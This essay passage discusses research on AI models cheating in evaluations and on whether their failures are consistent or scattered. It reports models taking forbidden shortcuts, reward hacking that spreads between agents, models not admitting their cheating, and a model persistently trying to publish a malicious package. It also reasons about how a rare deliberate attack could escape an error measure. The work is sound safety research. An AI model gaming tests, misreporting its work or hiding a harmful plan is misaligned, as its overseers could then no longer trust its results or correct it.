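The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also thinks training matters. In its own hacking tests, it counted a model as cheating if it took a shortcut that was against the rules or outside the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 475 runs each. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the rate shows no clear trend over three generations of OpenAI's models.

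The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI as saying that cheating depends substantially on training techniques and "not just raw capability". CyberScoop reported that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, but five models are too few to rule out a relationship. CyberScoop also notes that the problem could get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may cheat more effectively.

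### Why one model can have several cheating rates

A cheating rate depends on the test as well as the model, so cheating can appear to rise with ability in one organisation's tests and stay flat in another's. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate was unremarkable in AISI's tests, but Forkast reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by it than by any public model METR had evaluated before.

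The behaviour of other agents matters even more. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

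Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents that saw it still cheated. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheating agent cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

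A low rate of cheating by a single agent may be a poor predictor of how a team of the same agents will behave. Companies are more likely to use capable agents in large teams, so a team could cheat more than earlier ones even if each agent in it is more honest than its predecessors.

A model can also understand an instruction and still disobey it. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they didn't consistently admit it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. Better comprehension would help those models, but not any that understood the rules and broke them anyway.

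### Consistent errors and scattered ones

How a system fails also matters, because a system that always errs in the same direction is dangerous in a different way from one that errs at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models improve. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

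Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other when it tries the same task repeatedly. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Suppose an office asks three AI agents to order 100 boxes of paper each month.

| Boxes ordered | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
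|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 120 | 120 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| 80 or 120, equally often | 100 | 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 110 or 130, equally often | 120 | 400 | 100 | 20% |

The agent that always orders 120 has the same total error as the one that switches between 80 and 120, but the first behaves as if it had the wrong goal, while the second is just unreliable.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all well behind today's best models. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, fixing real software, and answering questions about safety. The models usually tried each task at least 30 times.

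The clearest finding was that errors became more scattered as a model reasoned longer or took more actions. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was about as accurate, but its errors were considerably more scattered.

Size had a less uniform effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy general knowledge questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

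Averaging several of a model's answers reduced their variance. With E answers, the variance falls to 1/E of its original value, while the bias stays the same. This works well for exam questions but not for actions such as deleting files, which can't be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They believe the targets in their test tasks were well chosen. If a target is wrong, however, they expect that error to dominate as more capable models eliminate the others. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that fully optimising an incomplete proxy can leave people worse off.

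### Objections to the measure

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) first objected to the paper's use of the word "incoherence". In ordinary English the word suggests a muddled agent that can't carry out a plan, but the paper uses it for the share of a model's error that is scattered rather than consistent, however large the total error is. A model that almost never errs is therefore highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. So a system can score low on incoherence without being competent, or high without being harmless.

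RobertM also argued that bias can come from a lack of ability, and that the small models that imitated the mathematical program missed their target because they weren't good enough to reach it, not because they had a different one. If so, their bias is weak evidence about whether a future system would pursue a wrong goal. The post also disputed the claim about size. In tests of Google's Gemma 3 models, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions, and slightly more scattered only on the hardest group.

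Another critic questioned the finding about long reasoning because a long argument may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. Splitting the answers to each question by length then wouldn't isolate a property of the models.

In a comment under RobertM's post, a member of the research team conceded that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligent systems. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" throughout. The team still defended its main argument that errors become more scattered on longer tasks and that larger models don't reliably fix this. It added that companies train models to make fewer errors, not to change the proportion that are consistent.

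The reply is reasonable for the models the researchers tested. The forecast about advanced AI is much less well supported, because it extends a mixed trend in small models to far more capable systems.

### Accidents and long plans

If the forecast is right, it should be reassuring about some dangers and worrying about others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of taking a random wrong turn at each step of a 500-step task. The chance that it gets through without a single one is

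0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

Scattered errors make a long secret plan less likely to succeed but an accident more likely. A plan that needed all 500 steps to go right would almost always fail, because there is a 99.3% chance of at least one error. But with enough access, a single error can cause a disaster, as the faulty CrowdStrike update showed.

The protection against plots disappears if the agent can correct its own mistakes. If it catches 99% of them in time, its chance of completing all 500 steps rises to about 95%. Companies want this ability because customers want long jobs done properly, and it would also prevent many accidents. But it would help an agent carry out a harmful plan as effectively as a useful one, so progress on reliability would bring back some of the danger that unreliability had removed.

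Error-incoherence could also miss a rare but deliberate attack. A model might carry out a harmful plan from start to finish in one run out of 100 and behave perfectly in the rest. If a harmful run counts as 1 and a good one as 0, the average is 0.01, so bias² is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. By this measure, 99% of the model's error is incoherent, although the plan was carefully organised.

The research team argued that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true of a model that does so in most runs, but not of one that waits for a rare opportunity. In the 2026 break-ins, behavior also varied between runs, yet models persisted within a run, as in Mythos 5's long effort to publish its malicious package. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four it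 disclosed. Many of those transcripts came from settings where a break-in was probably impossible, so the search doesn't show how often agents with real access break in.
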